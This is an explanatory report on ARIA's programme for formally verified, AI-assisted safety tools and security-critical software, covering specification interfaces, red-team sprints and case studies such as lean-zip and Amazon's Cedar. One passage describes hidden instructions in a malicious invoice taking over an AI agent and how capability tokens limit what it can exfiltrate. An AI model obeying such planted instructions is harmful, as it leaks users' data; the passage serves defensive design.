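HASH leads this part of the programme, and its interface project is called UHURA, after the translator in *Star Trek*. HASH's Dei Vilkinsons told ARIA that the hard part is finding the right level of abstraction, since users differ in what they need to see. His colleague Ciaran Morinan wanted non-technical people to be able to finish a task without facing "a thousand knobs and checkboxes", and experts to still have access to the details.

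Petrinaut already has an AI assistant for building models. According to HASH's *Text to simulation*, a user describes a process as they would to a colleague, and the assistant asks a short set of questions before it builds anything. For a refrigerated warehouse, it might ask whether a delayed shipment stays in the cold store or waits outside. The two answers lead to different Petri nets, so an assistant that guessed could produce a model that looks sound but misrepresents the warehouse.

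HASH's *Brunch* (2026) describes another tool, also called Brunch, which uses an AI-guided interview to turn a rough idea into a structured specification. The specification covers the background, design, requirements and acceptance criteria, which state how to tell whether a requirement has been met. For example, "keep the medicine cold" might be a requirement, and "between 2 and 8°C at every reading" an acceptance criterion. Someone would still have to translate the criterion into a formal language and decide what happens when a sensor fails to report.

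Ink & Switch had earlier demonstrated a way for people to audit an AI system's edits in its Patchwork software. A bot that enforced a style guide put its changes on a separate branch. The user saw the changes highlighted, could accept all or some of them, and could later see which edits the bot had made.

Highlighting shows a reviewer what changed, but not whether the original specification was right. ARIA therefore also wants auditing tools to look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such a tool might have helped with the earlier rule that a product can ship only with more than a year of shelf life left. It could show the user a product with a three-month shelf life sitting in the warehouse until it expires, where the mistake is much easier to recognise than in the formula.

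It is not clear how ARIA will find out whether any of this improves specifications. In its 2025 call, ARIA said it would judge the interfaces by reviews from teams across the programme. Those reviews can show whether researchers find a tool useful, but people can like a tool that doesn't help them notice errors. A better test would be to put known errors into specifications and compare how many of those errors people find with and without the tool. The TiCoder study, which measured how often developers correctly judged AI-written code, is closer to what ARIA needs.

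### What the teams have released

HASH has released the most, though its main components come from years of work on its own product. One of them, hgres, is a database engine that stores typed objects and the links between them. It records where data came from and tracks several kinds of time, so it can distinguish when a fact was true from when someone entered it. HASH says its software closely matches ARIA's requirements for the platform. That seems fair for structured storage and history, but HASH does not describe hgres as a proof checker. A type system that stops someone from entering a date as a temperature still cannot show that a shipment will stay cold.

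HASH's *Petrinaut Skill* (August 2026) lets an AI agent edit a Petri net one element at a time. When the agent deletes an element, the software can also delete whatever depends on it. An agent that edited the same net as text might leave an arrow pointing to nothing. The version listed as *petrinaut* stores each net as a document in Automerge, Ink & Switch's software for synchronising copies. This small experiment therefore already combines structured storage with local copies, though without the proofs.

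Ink & Switch is also building GAIOS, a platform for collaborative work that it derived from Patchwork. The lab's *Introducing GAIOS* describes the platform together with Keyhive, an access-control system. In a funding proposal, *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, the lab wrote that failure to achieve all of the programme's goals was, "on some level", the likely outcome, but that it could still deliver useful open-source components.

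Zeroth Research, a new non-profit in Birmingham whose team includes Mirco Giacobbe, has a plan for the part that HASH's software lacks. Its *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees* proposes one tool to generate proof obligations, which are conditions that somebody has to prove, and another to validate certificates. For the quantity that started at 2 and had to stay below 10, the first tool would produce the three conditions on *V* from the model and the limit. An AI system or a person would propose *V(x) = (7/3)ˣ* as the certificate, and the second tool would check it.

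ARIA is providing £1,168,007 for this. The team expects its biggest obstacle to be the "curse of dimensionality": the computation required grows extremely fast with the number of variables. Its members have published the earlier results on neural certificates for chips and random systems, but the proposal describes the general-purpose software as future work.

| Tool | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
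| hgres (HASH) | Structured storage with history | Released |
| Petrinaut (HASH) | Building and simulating Petri nets | Released; free to use |
| HashQL (HASH) | Querying linked data across different databases | Preview in May 2026 |
| Brunch (HASH) | Eliciting specifications | Public code, for experiments only |
| Petrinaut with Automerge | Letting agents edit synchronised models | Early experiment |
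| GAIOS (Ink & Switch) | Collaborative work on models | In development |
| Certificate tools (Zeroth Research) | Generating and checking proof obligations | Plan |
| Database that accepts changes only with proofs | Keeping false theorems out | ARIA's requirement in May 2026 |

Some of this work, such as HASH's Brunch, is still at an early stage. HASH created Brunch's public repository in March 2026, and by late May it had four stars and no forks. In its notes for the downloadable package, *Brunch*, HASH calls the project immature and does not yet recommend using it.

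### Whose preferences a specification records

An interview with one expert cannot settle how much risk other people should bear. ARIA offered £3.4 million for social scientists and lawyers to work on such questions and chose six teams. Markus Brill's project at the University of Warwick applies social choice theory, the mathematics of combining people's preferences, to safety. Aviv Ovadya's project at the AI & Democracy Foundation is about specifications that people reach by deliberating together. Others cover AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, and how to govern organisations that develop advanced AI.

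The method of combining preferences can change how much risk a specification allows. Suppose hospitals would accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of a blackout, factories 1 in 10,000 and households 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 2,700, the median is 1 in 10,000, and using the strictest value gives the hospitals a veto. If households exaggerated and said 1 in 100, the average would rise to about 1 in 300, but the median would stay the same. The median is therefore harder to manipulate, but it ignores how badly a blackout would hurt the hospitals. Any of these numbers would make a valid specification. The projects have given ARIA ways to approach the choice, but in May 2026 it still listed combining preferences among its open challenges, especially when information about them is incomplete.

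The remaining project, at the University of Birmingham and the CISPA research centre in Germany, is on privacy-preserving verification. ARIA wants companies to be able to prove that a certificate is valid without revealing sensitive information. This could help with supply chains, where many companies will not share their data. A regulator could then confirm that a secret model meets a public safety limit, but would still need another way to check whether the model describes the real supply chain.

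## Verified software for critical systems, 2026

Verified software avoids most of the objections to ARIA's original plan. In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million to teams that would build security-critical software, use AI to prove it secure, and let professional attackers try to break it.

### Why defenders might win

AI has made security holes much easier to find. ARIA gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Claude Mythos Preview found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. This seems to favour attackers, since defenders have to secure every entry point to keep them out.

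ARIA argues that the attackers' advantage comes from the way people build software now and need not last. It limits the argument to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits to code running on hardware. An attack of this kind works by finding an input that drives a program into a state its designers did not intend. Suppose the designers can specify the permitted states and prove two things:

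*the program starts in a permitted state;*

*no input can take it from a permitted state to a forbidden one.*

Then no sequence of inputs can put the system in a forbidden state, no matter how many attackers there are or how good their AI is.

In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, argues that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install each fix, often on old systems that cannot easily be stopped. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once. The verified replacement is just as slow to install, but operators install it once instead of after every discovery.

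ARIA excludes social engineering (such as tricking an employee into giving away a password), misconfiguration, supply-chain compromise and physical side channels (such as working out a secret key from a chip's power consumption). It cites estimates that "pure cyber" attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Verified software would probably save less than that, because some attackers who met a verified server would turn to phishing instead. ARIA responds that defenders could then concentrate on the remaining routes, and that a successful attack would cost attackers more.

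Verifying only some programs also helps less than one might expect. Suppose a company exposes ten programs to the internet, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing a hole that attackers can find. The chance of at least one such hole is 65%. Verifying five of the programs perfectly reduces it only to 41%. Putting one verified program in front of all ten is better, because attackers have to get through it first. ARIA therefore asked for components at choke points, such as gateways and the boundaries between programs. HACMS used the same idea when it confined the red team to one partition of a helicopter's computer.

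The argument applies only to the layers that a proof covers, so ARIA wants proofs to extend from source code down to compiled code, the processor's instructions and finally its circuits. One obstacle is that processor makers typically describe their instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and the ambiguities become apparent only when two implementations behave differently.

### Eight-week sprints

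ARIA planned to fund three to six blue teams to build and verify software, at £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent red team to attack it, for £2–3 million. The first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, and all were due to end by November 2027.

The work runs in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and verifies it against a stated specification and threat model (an account of who might attack and what they can do). The red team can watch all of this and prepare its attacks.
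2. For one week, the red team tries to break the component. It reports what it tried and how to reproduce anything that worked.
3. For one week, the blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

ARIA chose short cycles because AI may be able to prove much more by the end of the programme than at the start. It expects a blue team to have two to four people and spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. The schedule fits about seven sprints, with breaks between some, so computing could cost £1.4 million per team, or 40–56% of the budget. In the seL4 project, the main cost was years of expert labour.

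The red team's budget is tight by comparison. If it attacks five components in each of seven sprints, it has between £57,000 and £86,000 per attack, including a share of the monitoring and reporting costs. HACMS gave its red team six weeks at a time. Today's attackers can use AI, but a component that survives for one week has still passed a fairly mild test. Surviving repeated attacks would be stronger evidence, and some teams may allow for this by building each target on the last.

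ARIA will judge the projects on the importance of the target, the precision of the specification, the realism of the threat model and how clearly the team explains what remains in the trusted base. It will also consider how the component performs against the red team, how much AI added to what the team could do, and whether anyone is likely to use the result. There is no numerical threshold. The HACMS red team also attacked the original vehicles, but ARIA's plan for the sprints does not include such a comparison, so if an attack fails, it may be hard to tell whether the proof, the careful design or the short time limit was responsible.

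Teams will own the software but must publish their specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps towards deployment within a year of finishing, ARIA can require it to release the software openly or can transfer the commercial rights.

### Six example targets

ARIA described six possible targets in detail, though applicants could propose others. Two of the six concern protocols that almost everyone depends on: SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers, and TLS, which web browsers use to encrypt their connections.

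| Target | What a team would prove | What lies outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| WireGuard control plane | Only authorised devices can learn about and reach one another | The encrypted tunnels; the issuing of identities |
| SSH boundary | No input corrupts memory or gets round the login | Cryptographic routines; the operating system |
| TLS 1.3 server | The server follows the standard and cannot be tricked into weaker settings | Cryptographic routines, certificate checks, hardware, side channels |
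| Output mediation for AI | Every output passes through the listed checks, in order | Whether the checks are any good |
| Proof-checking kernel | The kernel accepts only valid proofs | The tools that search for proofs |
| Runtime for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools and data it has permission for | What the agent does with its permissions |

Testing is not enough to rule out bugs that depend on timing. In 2024 researchers disclosed one in SSH, called regreSSHion, that could give an attacker complete control of a server. A timer could interrupt the SSH program while it was rearranging its memory, and the code that handled the interruption used the same half-arranged memory. A test finds this bug only if the timer goes off at exactly the wrong moment. ARIA wants a proof that covers every possible order of events, including interruptions.

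The two AI targets are modest versions of the gatekeeper. In output mediation, the proof would show that nothing can bypass the checks, but it would still hold if the checks approved everything. The original gatekeeper would also have required a proof that the approved action was safe.

The runtime for agents would use capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each give access to one thing. For example, an AI agent might have one token for reading a folder of invoices and another for sending email to the accounts department. If hidden instructions in a malicious invoice take over the agent, it can send the accounts department nonsense, but it cannot read the payroll or write to anyone else. If its second token allowed email to any address, the agent could send the invoices to a criminal without breaking any rule that the proof covers. The protection therefore depends on choosing the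 right permissions, but the guarantee holds whether the agent is hostile or confused, and it doesn't require anyone to predict how the agent will behave.

A verified proof-checking kernel would protect all the other work, since AI systems that search for proofs may also find flaws in the checker. A team would have to define the checker's logic, prove that the kernel's code follows it, and prove that the logic never leads to a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the last proof would have to assume something stronger. An easier precaution is to run important proofs through several independently written kernels, because disagreement between them exposes bugs that no single kernel would reveal (Lean, 2026).

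### Remote access to a waterworks

ARIA's first target, the WireGuard control plane, could guard the network boundary of a power or water system. WireGuard creates encrypted tunnels between devices. Each device has a secret key, a matching public key and a list of the public keys of the devices it will communicate with. It ignores all other traffic. On a large network, the control plane writes these lists and keeps them up to date. ARIA thinks most of the operational risk lies in the control plane. Tailscale and Cloudflare run widely used control planes, but nobody has formally verified them.

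Suppose a waterworks has a pump controller, a data server, an engineer's laptop and a contractor's tablet. The policy lets the laptop reach both machines but lets the tablet reach only the data server. The pump controller's list should then contain the laptop alone, and the data server's list should contain the laptop and the tablet. For any two devices *a* and *b*, the specification could be:

*b is on a's list if and only if both are enrolled and the policy lets them connect.*

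The proof follows the same pattern as the one for seL4. The statement is true at the start, when no device is enrolled and every list is empty. The team then proves that each operation keeps it true: enrolling a device, approving it, replacing its key, changing the policy and revoking access. The lists are therefore still right after any number of operations.

Both halves of "if and only if" matter. ARIA's description of the product requires "exactly" the configuration the policy calls for, but its sketch of the specification requires only that unauthorised devices stay out. A control plane that gave every device an empty list would satisfy that sketch but leave the engineer unable to reach the pumps.

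#### The stolen tablet

Revocation is harder than the other operations. If somebody steals the contractor's tablet, the control plane removes it from the data server's list, but the removal takes effect only when the data server receives the new list. A thief who can block that message can keep using the tablet to reach the server. ARIA's threat model includes attackers who interfere with the control plane's messages or exploit out-of-date configurations. The proof above covers the lists the control plane has written, which may differ from the lists the devices are using.

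No control plane can make a device obey a message that never arrives. The designers could instead give every list an expiry time, say 10 minutes after the control plane issues it, and have each device discard expired lists. The specification would then include:

*if the control plane revokes b at time t, no device accepts traffic from b after t + 10 minutes.*

Any list that contains the tablet must date from before *t*, because the control plane leaves the tablet off every later list. A list from before *t* expires by *t* + 10 minutes, after which no valid list contains the tablet. (If clocks can differ by up to 30 seconds, the limit becomes 10 minutes and 30 seconds.)

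Because the lists expire after 10 minutes, a longer control plane failure would lock the engineer out of the pumps, perhaps during a flood. An expiry time of a day would make this less likely but would give a thief up to a day of access. The waterworks has to decide which risk is worse.

Even a perfect control plane would leave attackers several ways in. If an attacker persuades the help desk to enrol another laptop as the engineer's, the control plane will correctly connect it to the pumps, because ARIA treats the issuing of identities as a trusted input. An attacker who takes over the real laptop can reach whatever the engineer can. The policy may also be wrong. The proof would not rule out that kind of misconfiguration, but it would eliminate the kind where the policy is right and the devices don't follow it, so this target covers a small part of a route that ARIA excluded.

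### The eight projects

By 2 December 2026 ARIA had announced eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in total funding, an average of £2.75 million each. It had originally planned for no more than six blue teams. The projects cover both hardware and software, and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's programme page describes them only as a group, without listing their teams, the properties they will prove or their proof tools.

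The page also gives no results from the first sprint. If the first teams started on time, the red team attacked their work in mid-October, and the teams were nearing the end of their second six-week building period in early December. ARIA wants the red team's reports to be clear enough to serve as an external record of how well each system withstood attack. If ARIA publishes them, they would be the most useful evidence from the programme so far.

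Containing AI agents matches the sixth example target, although a team could approach it differently. Android is attractive because one proof about a shared component could protect many people. But phones get updates through their manufacturers, and older models often stop getting them, so verified code could take years to reach everyone.

ARIA also ran an autumn round for more blue teams. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, applications closed on 31 October and applicants were to hear back on 30 November. The eight projects probably come from the summer round, because ARIA allows up to four weeks between announcing results to applicants and signing contracts. ARIA expected to fund only a small number of projects through these later rounds and said it might make no awards in some of them. On its programme page, ARIA does not attribute any award to the autumn round.

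### zlib in Lean

Almost every computer contains zlib, a data compression library. Earlier in 2026 a team at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib in Lean and prove that the new version, lean-zip, worked. Ten AI agents built the program and its proofs autonomously, according to *who watches the watchers* on kirancodes.me.

One of the main theorems has the name *zlib_decompressSingle_compress*. In simplified form it is:

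*for every string of bytes d and every compression level n: decompress(compress(d, n)) = d.*

Compressing data and then decompressing it always gives back the original. The compression level sets how much computation the program uses to shrink the data.

zlib's method has two main stages. It first replaces repetition with references, so that "banana banana" becomes "banana " followed by an instruction to go back seven characters and copy six. It then gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. A proof can treat the stages separately. If *E₁* and *E₂* are the two stages of compression and *D₁* and *D₂* undo them, a team has to prove

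*D₁(E₁(x)) = x for every x, and D₂(E₂(y)) = y for every y.*

It follows that *D₁(D₂(E₂(E₁(x)))) = x*. The compression level affects which repetitions the first stage looks for, but decompression follows whatever instructions it is given.

The round-trip theorem is a strong guarantee against lost or corrupted data, because it rules out every file that would fail to survive compression and decompression, including those a test suite could easily miss. However, a compressor that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, as would one that used a private format no other program could read. The important gap for security is that the theorem covers only files produced by lean-zip's own compressor, whereas an attacker would send a file made another way.

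#### Bugs after the proof

An audit tested lean-zip with Claude and with AFL, a program that generates huge numbers of unusual inputs in the hope of causing a crash. jmason.ie (2026) quotes its conclusions. The auditor found two serious bugs:

| Bug | Where it was | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: an input could exhaust the computer's memory | lean-zip | Nobody had specified a limit on memory |
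| Heap overflow: the program could write past the end of a block of memory | The C++ runtime that compiled Lean programs use | The proofs assume that the runtime is correct |

The first bug came from a missing specification. For instance, a compressed file can list an expanded size of a terabyte, and a program that immediately sets aside that much memory will fail, even though the round-trip theorem would still be true. The second bug was in the trusted base, and a developer had already proposed a fix. This bug could affect many programs besides lean-zip, including Lean's own tools, because they use the same runtime.

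The audit found no errors in what the proofs covered and no out-of-bounds reads in the C code that Lean generated. The auditor thought the code remarkably robust and reported that both AFL and Claude had struggled to find anything. Similarly, tests of CompCert found bugs around the compiler's verified middle but not in it. Whether lean-zip was "verified software with bugs" depends partly on how the term is defined, but its users run the whole program, including the parts the proofs don't cover.

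#### The ordinary zlib

Recent memory errors in the C version give some idea of how much the rewrite gained. zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists errors that people and AI systems have found in that version. In one, a function could write up to 8 megabytes beyond a 32-kilobyte buffer. That bug affected every version from 1.2.8, released in 2013, to 1.3.2. Claude Opus 5.5 found another of the listed errors.

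Most of these bugs are in functions that ordinary compression and decompression never call, or occur only after an unusual sequence of calls. The round-trip theorem could therefore have been true of the C version too. lean-zip avoids such errors mainly because the Lean language does not let ordinary code read or write outside a block of memory. This protection doesn't need AI or a theorem about compression, and languages such as Rust provide much of it. The proof adds the guarantee that decompressing compressed data returns the original, which a safe language cannot provide.

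### Arithmetic for cryptography

The Beneficial AI Foundation chose a more mathematical target, curve25519-dalek, a Rust library of elliptic-curve arithmetic that programs such as Signal use to agree on secret keys. Its specification is unusually clear because mathematicians have already defined the right answers.

Nearly all the library's work consists of adding and multiplying whole numbers modulo *p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19*, which means keeping only the remainder after division by *p*. A processor works with 64 bits at a time, so on such machines the library stores each number in five pieces, called limbs:

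*value(a) = a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄*

The choice of *p* makes the remainder easy to find. Because *2²⁵⁵* leaves remainder 19 when divided by *p*, anything that overflows past the top limb can be multiplied by 19 and added back in at the bottom. The same trick works in decimal with 97, which is 100 − 3. To reduce 215, we multiply the 2 hundreds by 3 and add the remaining 15, which gives 21, the remainder when 215 is divided by 97.

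A specification for multiplication could be:

*if every limb of a and b is below 2⁵⁴, then value(mul(a, b)) leaves the same remainder as value(a) × value(b), and every limb of the result is below 2⁵².*

The condition on the inputs prevents overflow. Before carrying, the lowest limb of the product is

*a₀b₀ + 19(a₁b₄ + a₂b₃ + a₃b₂ + a₄b₁).*

Each product is below *2¹⁰⁸*, and the sum counts as 77 of them (one, plus four times 19), so the total is below *2¹¹⁵* and fits in the 128 bits available. The limit on the result makes it usable in the next calculation. Adding two results gives limbs below *2⁵³*, and adding two of those sums gives limbs below *2⁵⁴*, so a program can add twice before it has to multiply. This is the same assume-guarantee reasoning as for the wind farm and the battery.

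Random testing is poor at finding mistakes in such code. If an error occurs only when one limb has a particular 51-bit value, a tester trying a billion random inputs a second would take about 26 days on average to find it. An attacker who reads the code can construct the bad input directly.

Arithmetic is only the bottom layer, beneath operations on points of the curve, key exchange and the messaging protocol. Proving the arithmetic correct also does not show that the program takes the same time whatever the secret key is. This property is best checked in the compiled code, because a compiler can introduce key-dependent steps that were not in the source code. The security of the whole scheme also depends on the underlying mathematical problem being hard to solve, which no one has proved.

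The foundation, Signal and the Lean FRO are partners in Signal Shot, one of several efforts to verify Signal. Another, Google DeepMind's proof about Signal's core cryptography, is about 15 times as long as the original seL4 proof.

### Proofs about compiled code

A proof about Lean or Rust code holds for the compiled program only if the compiler is correct. Two efforts in October 2026 avoided relying on the compiler by proving properties of the machine code itself.

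In the larger effort, Anthropic and the company Theorem worked on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually tests open-source software with unusual inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the approach as turning tests into proofs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. A failed proof attempt can be useful because the place where it fails may be a real bug.

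Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, as Smith reports. That is about 1.5 million lines per library, or more than seven times the length of the original seL4 proof. The result is narrower than seL4's, however, because it covers security properties and not everything the libraries are supposed to do. Starting from tests also has a limitation. A theorem based on a test covers every input to that test, but only for the functions the test calls, in the order it calls them. The 8-megabyte error in zlib needed an unusual order of calls, so a proof based on a test that never made those calls would have missed it. (The label on that error, THM-ZLIB-001, suggests that Theorem was the one to report it.)

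The other effort comes from two security companies. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the companies believe is the first published proof to cover an entire Linux program on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. Earlier work on machine code often used simpler processor designs because x86 has a huge, irregular set of instructions. The proof also covers the standard C library inside the program. Experts guided AI models in building the proof, and the companies hope to reuse the framework for other programs.

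At this level, the same method works whichever language or compiler produced the program. People still have to trust that the formal description of x86 is correct, that the chip matches it, and that the assumptions about how Linux responds to the program hold.

#### Which object the proof describes

Other AI-assisted projects work with a formal model of the program instead of the running code. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software toolkit in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in experts being needed, but they are right on their main point, that a proof about the AI's model applies to the code only if the two agree. The method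 is excellent for finding bugs but does not establish whether the code is correct. They add that a formal model can also help with ordinary testing, because a tester can run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results.

Some specifications come almost free. In Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, one of the examples is Harmonic's work on a C library for large numbers. Its system Aristotle fixed bugs in the library and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original:

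*for every input x: fast(x) = original(x).*

The original library serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. But the faster version must then reproduce any bugs in the original, so it helps to find them first.

| Work | What the proof describes | Property |
|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | A program in Lean | Decompression restores the original data |
| Anthropic and Theorem | Compiled code of 123 libraries | Security properties |
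| Zellic and V12 (Leip) | One complete x86 program | Its behaviour when run under Linux |
| Harmonic (Fonseca) | A C library for large numbers | A faster version matches the original |
| Cherny's experiment (Tolmach and Klaus) | A model that AI wrote of the code | Whatever the AI chose to state about the model |

#### Getting people to use it

Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the result. Such plans matter for zlib because many programs include the C version, and their developers would have to switch to lean-zip, accept any loss of speed, and ship Lean's runtime.

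Proofs about existing compiled code let users keep the software they already have, but each proof applies to only one particular file of machine code. A Linux distributor that compiles the same library with different settings gets a different file, and so does anyone who compiles a new version. The proof search then has to be run again, which is practical only if AI can usually repair the old proof without much help.

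## What the tools are worth without a full guarantee

Repairing proofs at every release costs money, so a verified program has to prevent enough trouble to justify the expense. A similar test applies to the other tools. Without a gatekeeper to combine them, each is worth only what people can do with it on its own:

| Kind of tool | What it guarantees alone | What has to be right | Users outside the safety programmes | Upkeep when the system changes |
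|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling languages and platforms | A model is well formed, though perhaps inaccurate | The model | Few so far, mostly close to the developers | Someone revises the model |
| Proof certificates | A limit on risk within a model | The model and the checker | Mainly researchers | Someone finds and checks a new certificate |
| AI provers | A conclusion follows from its assumptions | The checker and the statement | Mathematicians, AI companies, security firms | Old proofs may need repair |
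| AI-written specifications | Nothing, but they help to find bugs | Someone's judgement of whether the code or the specification is wrong | Teams that test complex software | AI revises them and someone reviews the changes |
| Verified software | A stated property holds for every input | Specification, compiler, hardware, and the unverified code around it | Users of Firefox, Chrome and Amazon's cloud | Someone repairs the proofs before each release |

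Verified software has the longest record outside research, so most of the evidence comes from there.

### Where the bugs were

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which follow a protocol to stay in agreement when messages go missing or arrive twice. The researchers found 16 bugs:

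- 11 in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk
- three in the verification tools
- two in specifications

The search took more than eight months and turned up no bugs in the protocols themselves. A typical shim-layer bug crashed a Verdi server because the code did not handle requests that arrived in pieces. A more alarming bug caused IronFleet's build tool to miss the error message and report success if the prover crashed, so the tool could approve a program that had not passed verification.

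IronFleet's developers disputed that one of the specification bugs was a bug. Their code ignored duplicate requests, but the specification did not require it to. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled that part of the code, the program still passed verification, even though a counter built on it could now add 1 twice for a single request. *MutDafny* (2025) follows up this work by making small changes to Dafny programs to assess their specifications. Its experiments cover 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs.

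For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols. This is good evidence that the proofs worked, but it also shows how little they covered. A perfect protocol would have removed about 2% of the reported bugs, whereas 70% were in storage and management tools, which none of the three verified systems had attempted on that scale. (A protocol bug may do more harm than most, so the count probably understates the benefit.)

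John Regehr's tests of C compilers fit the same pattern. They found no errors in CompCert's verified middle stage, which optimises code, but found bugs in that stage of all ten other compilers. His group reported 202 bugs in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two open-source compilers it tested most, and 11 in CompCert by Fonseca and colleagues' count. These totals are weaker evidence because they partly reflect where the group spent its time. Xavier Leroy responded to the CompCert reports by extending its proof to some of the code where the bugs had been.

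#### A dispute over verified cryptography

Later evidence is less favourable. Karthikeyan Bhargavan worked on two libraries of cryptographic routines, HACL* and the newer libcrux. HACL* has 135,000 lines of C and assembly that a compiler generated from verified source code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified 1% (Bhargavan, 2026, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*). Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and invited people to look for one.

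*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that put bytes in the wrong order on some machines and caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software (2026), had announced three bugs of this kind in reply to Bhargavan. Two were in the mathematical specification of an encryption standard, and one was in a proof that the documentation described as complete.

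Both accounts can be largely right, because Bhargavan was describing code and most of the four errors Kobeissi reported were in the definitions that the code had to match. But a user who hears that a library is "verified" will not draw that distinction. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptography and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how clearly they documented what their proofs covered and whether they re-ran those proofs automatically.

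Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs, and Kobeissi reported 13. With the two in lean-zip, the total is 31, of which 24 were in unverified code or tools and seven were in specifications or proofs. A team with a limited testing budget should therefore start with the interfaces between verified code and everything else. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit for those interfaces, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they reported.

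None of these studies shows that proof is the best use of a budget. In a post to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that verified software should be compared with software that other methods have made reliable for the same money. The objection is fair, and no study seems to have made that comparison.

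### Cryptography in browsers

Mozilla (2017) announced that Firefox would use parts of HACL*, and believed it was the first major browser to take such a step. The Linux kernel also uses code from the library. MIT researchers built Fiat Cryptography, which generates cryptographic code and its proof together. By 2019, most secure connections opened in Chrome used its code, according to MIT News' *Automated cryptocode generator is helping secure the web*.

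Cryptography suits verification because its routines are short and, as with curve25519-dalek, mathematicians have already defined the right answers. HACL* was also easy to adopt because its compiler produces C, so Firefox's engineers could replace existing C code with it without learning a proof language. They still set criteria for the code and a process for maintaining it before accepting any of it (*Shipping (some) HACL*). Firefox users only had to install updates.

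### Authorization at Amazon

Amazon's cloud customers write policies about who may read or change their data. An authorization engine checks requests against these policies more than a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon replaced the engine with a verified one, which it wrote in Dafny and translated to Java. The project took four years, and the new engine went into service in 2024 without incident.

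The old engine had no formal specification, so the team worked one out from its code and documentation. To check the result, the team ran both engines on live requests and compared their answers. This exposed errors that no proof could have caught. For example, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the specification simple. If a permission ends half a second after noon, a request 0.3 seconds after noon is in time. Without milliseconds, both times become noon, so an engine that requires the request to come before the end refuses it. The team went through eight versions before the two engines gave the same answers on 10¹⁵ requests, which is nearly 12 days of full traffic.

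A third of the effort went into specification, code and proofs, a third into the translation to Java, and a third into testing. If AI had written all the proofs with no human effort, it would have saved well under a third of the work, though it could have helped with the other parts too.

Amazon says the main benefit is that it can now change the engine with confidence. Engineers can prove that a faster method gives the same answers before anyone uses it. The new engine is three times as fast as the old one, and the team observed no errors from the optimisations. Verification projects can seldom offer speed as a selling point, although some of the gain may simply come from rewriting an old program.

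#### Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for similar policies, and other companies can build it into their own products. One of its theorems is:

*if any "forbid" policy applies to a request, the answer is no, whatever the "permit" policies say.*

If one policy lets editors open a document and another forbids interns from opening it, an intern who is also an editor cannot open it.

The theorem is about a model of Cedar written in Lean. The product is written in Rust, and nobody has proved that it matches the model. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the available tools for verifying Rust could not handle the product's code, and that few programmers know Lean well enough to maintain a product in it. Cedar's developers instead compare the two versions on random inputs, and by 2026 they were running about 100 million of these tests a night (Pant,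 2026, *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*).

Disselkoen and colleagues found 25 bugs in these ways:

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems about the model | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 |
| Testing the Rust code without the model | 11 |

One of the four was an endless loop that testing would probably have missed. But testing the product against the model led to more discoveries than proving theorems about the model did. The model is also short, at about 1,700 lines compared with the product's 15,700, so people can read it to find out what Cedar is supposed to do.

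AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* lists Cloudflare and MongoDB among Cedar's adopters. The CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects independently of any one company, accepted Cedar in October 2025 at its "Sandbox" level for early-stage projects (CNCF).

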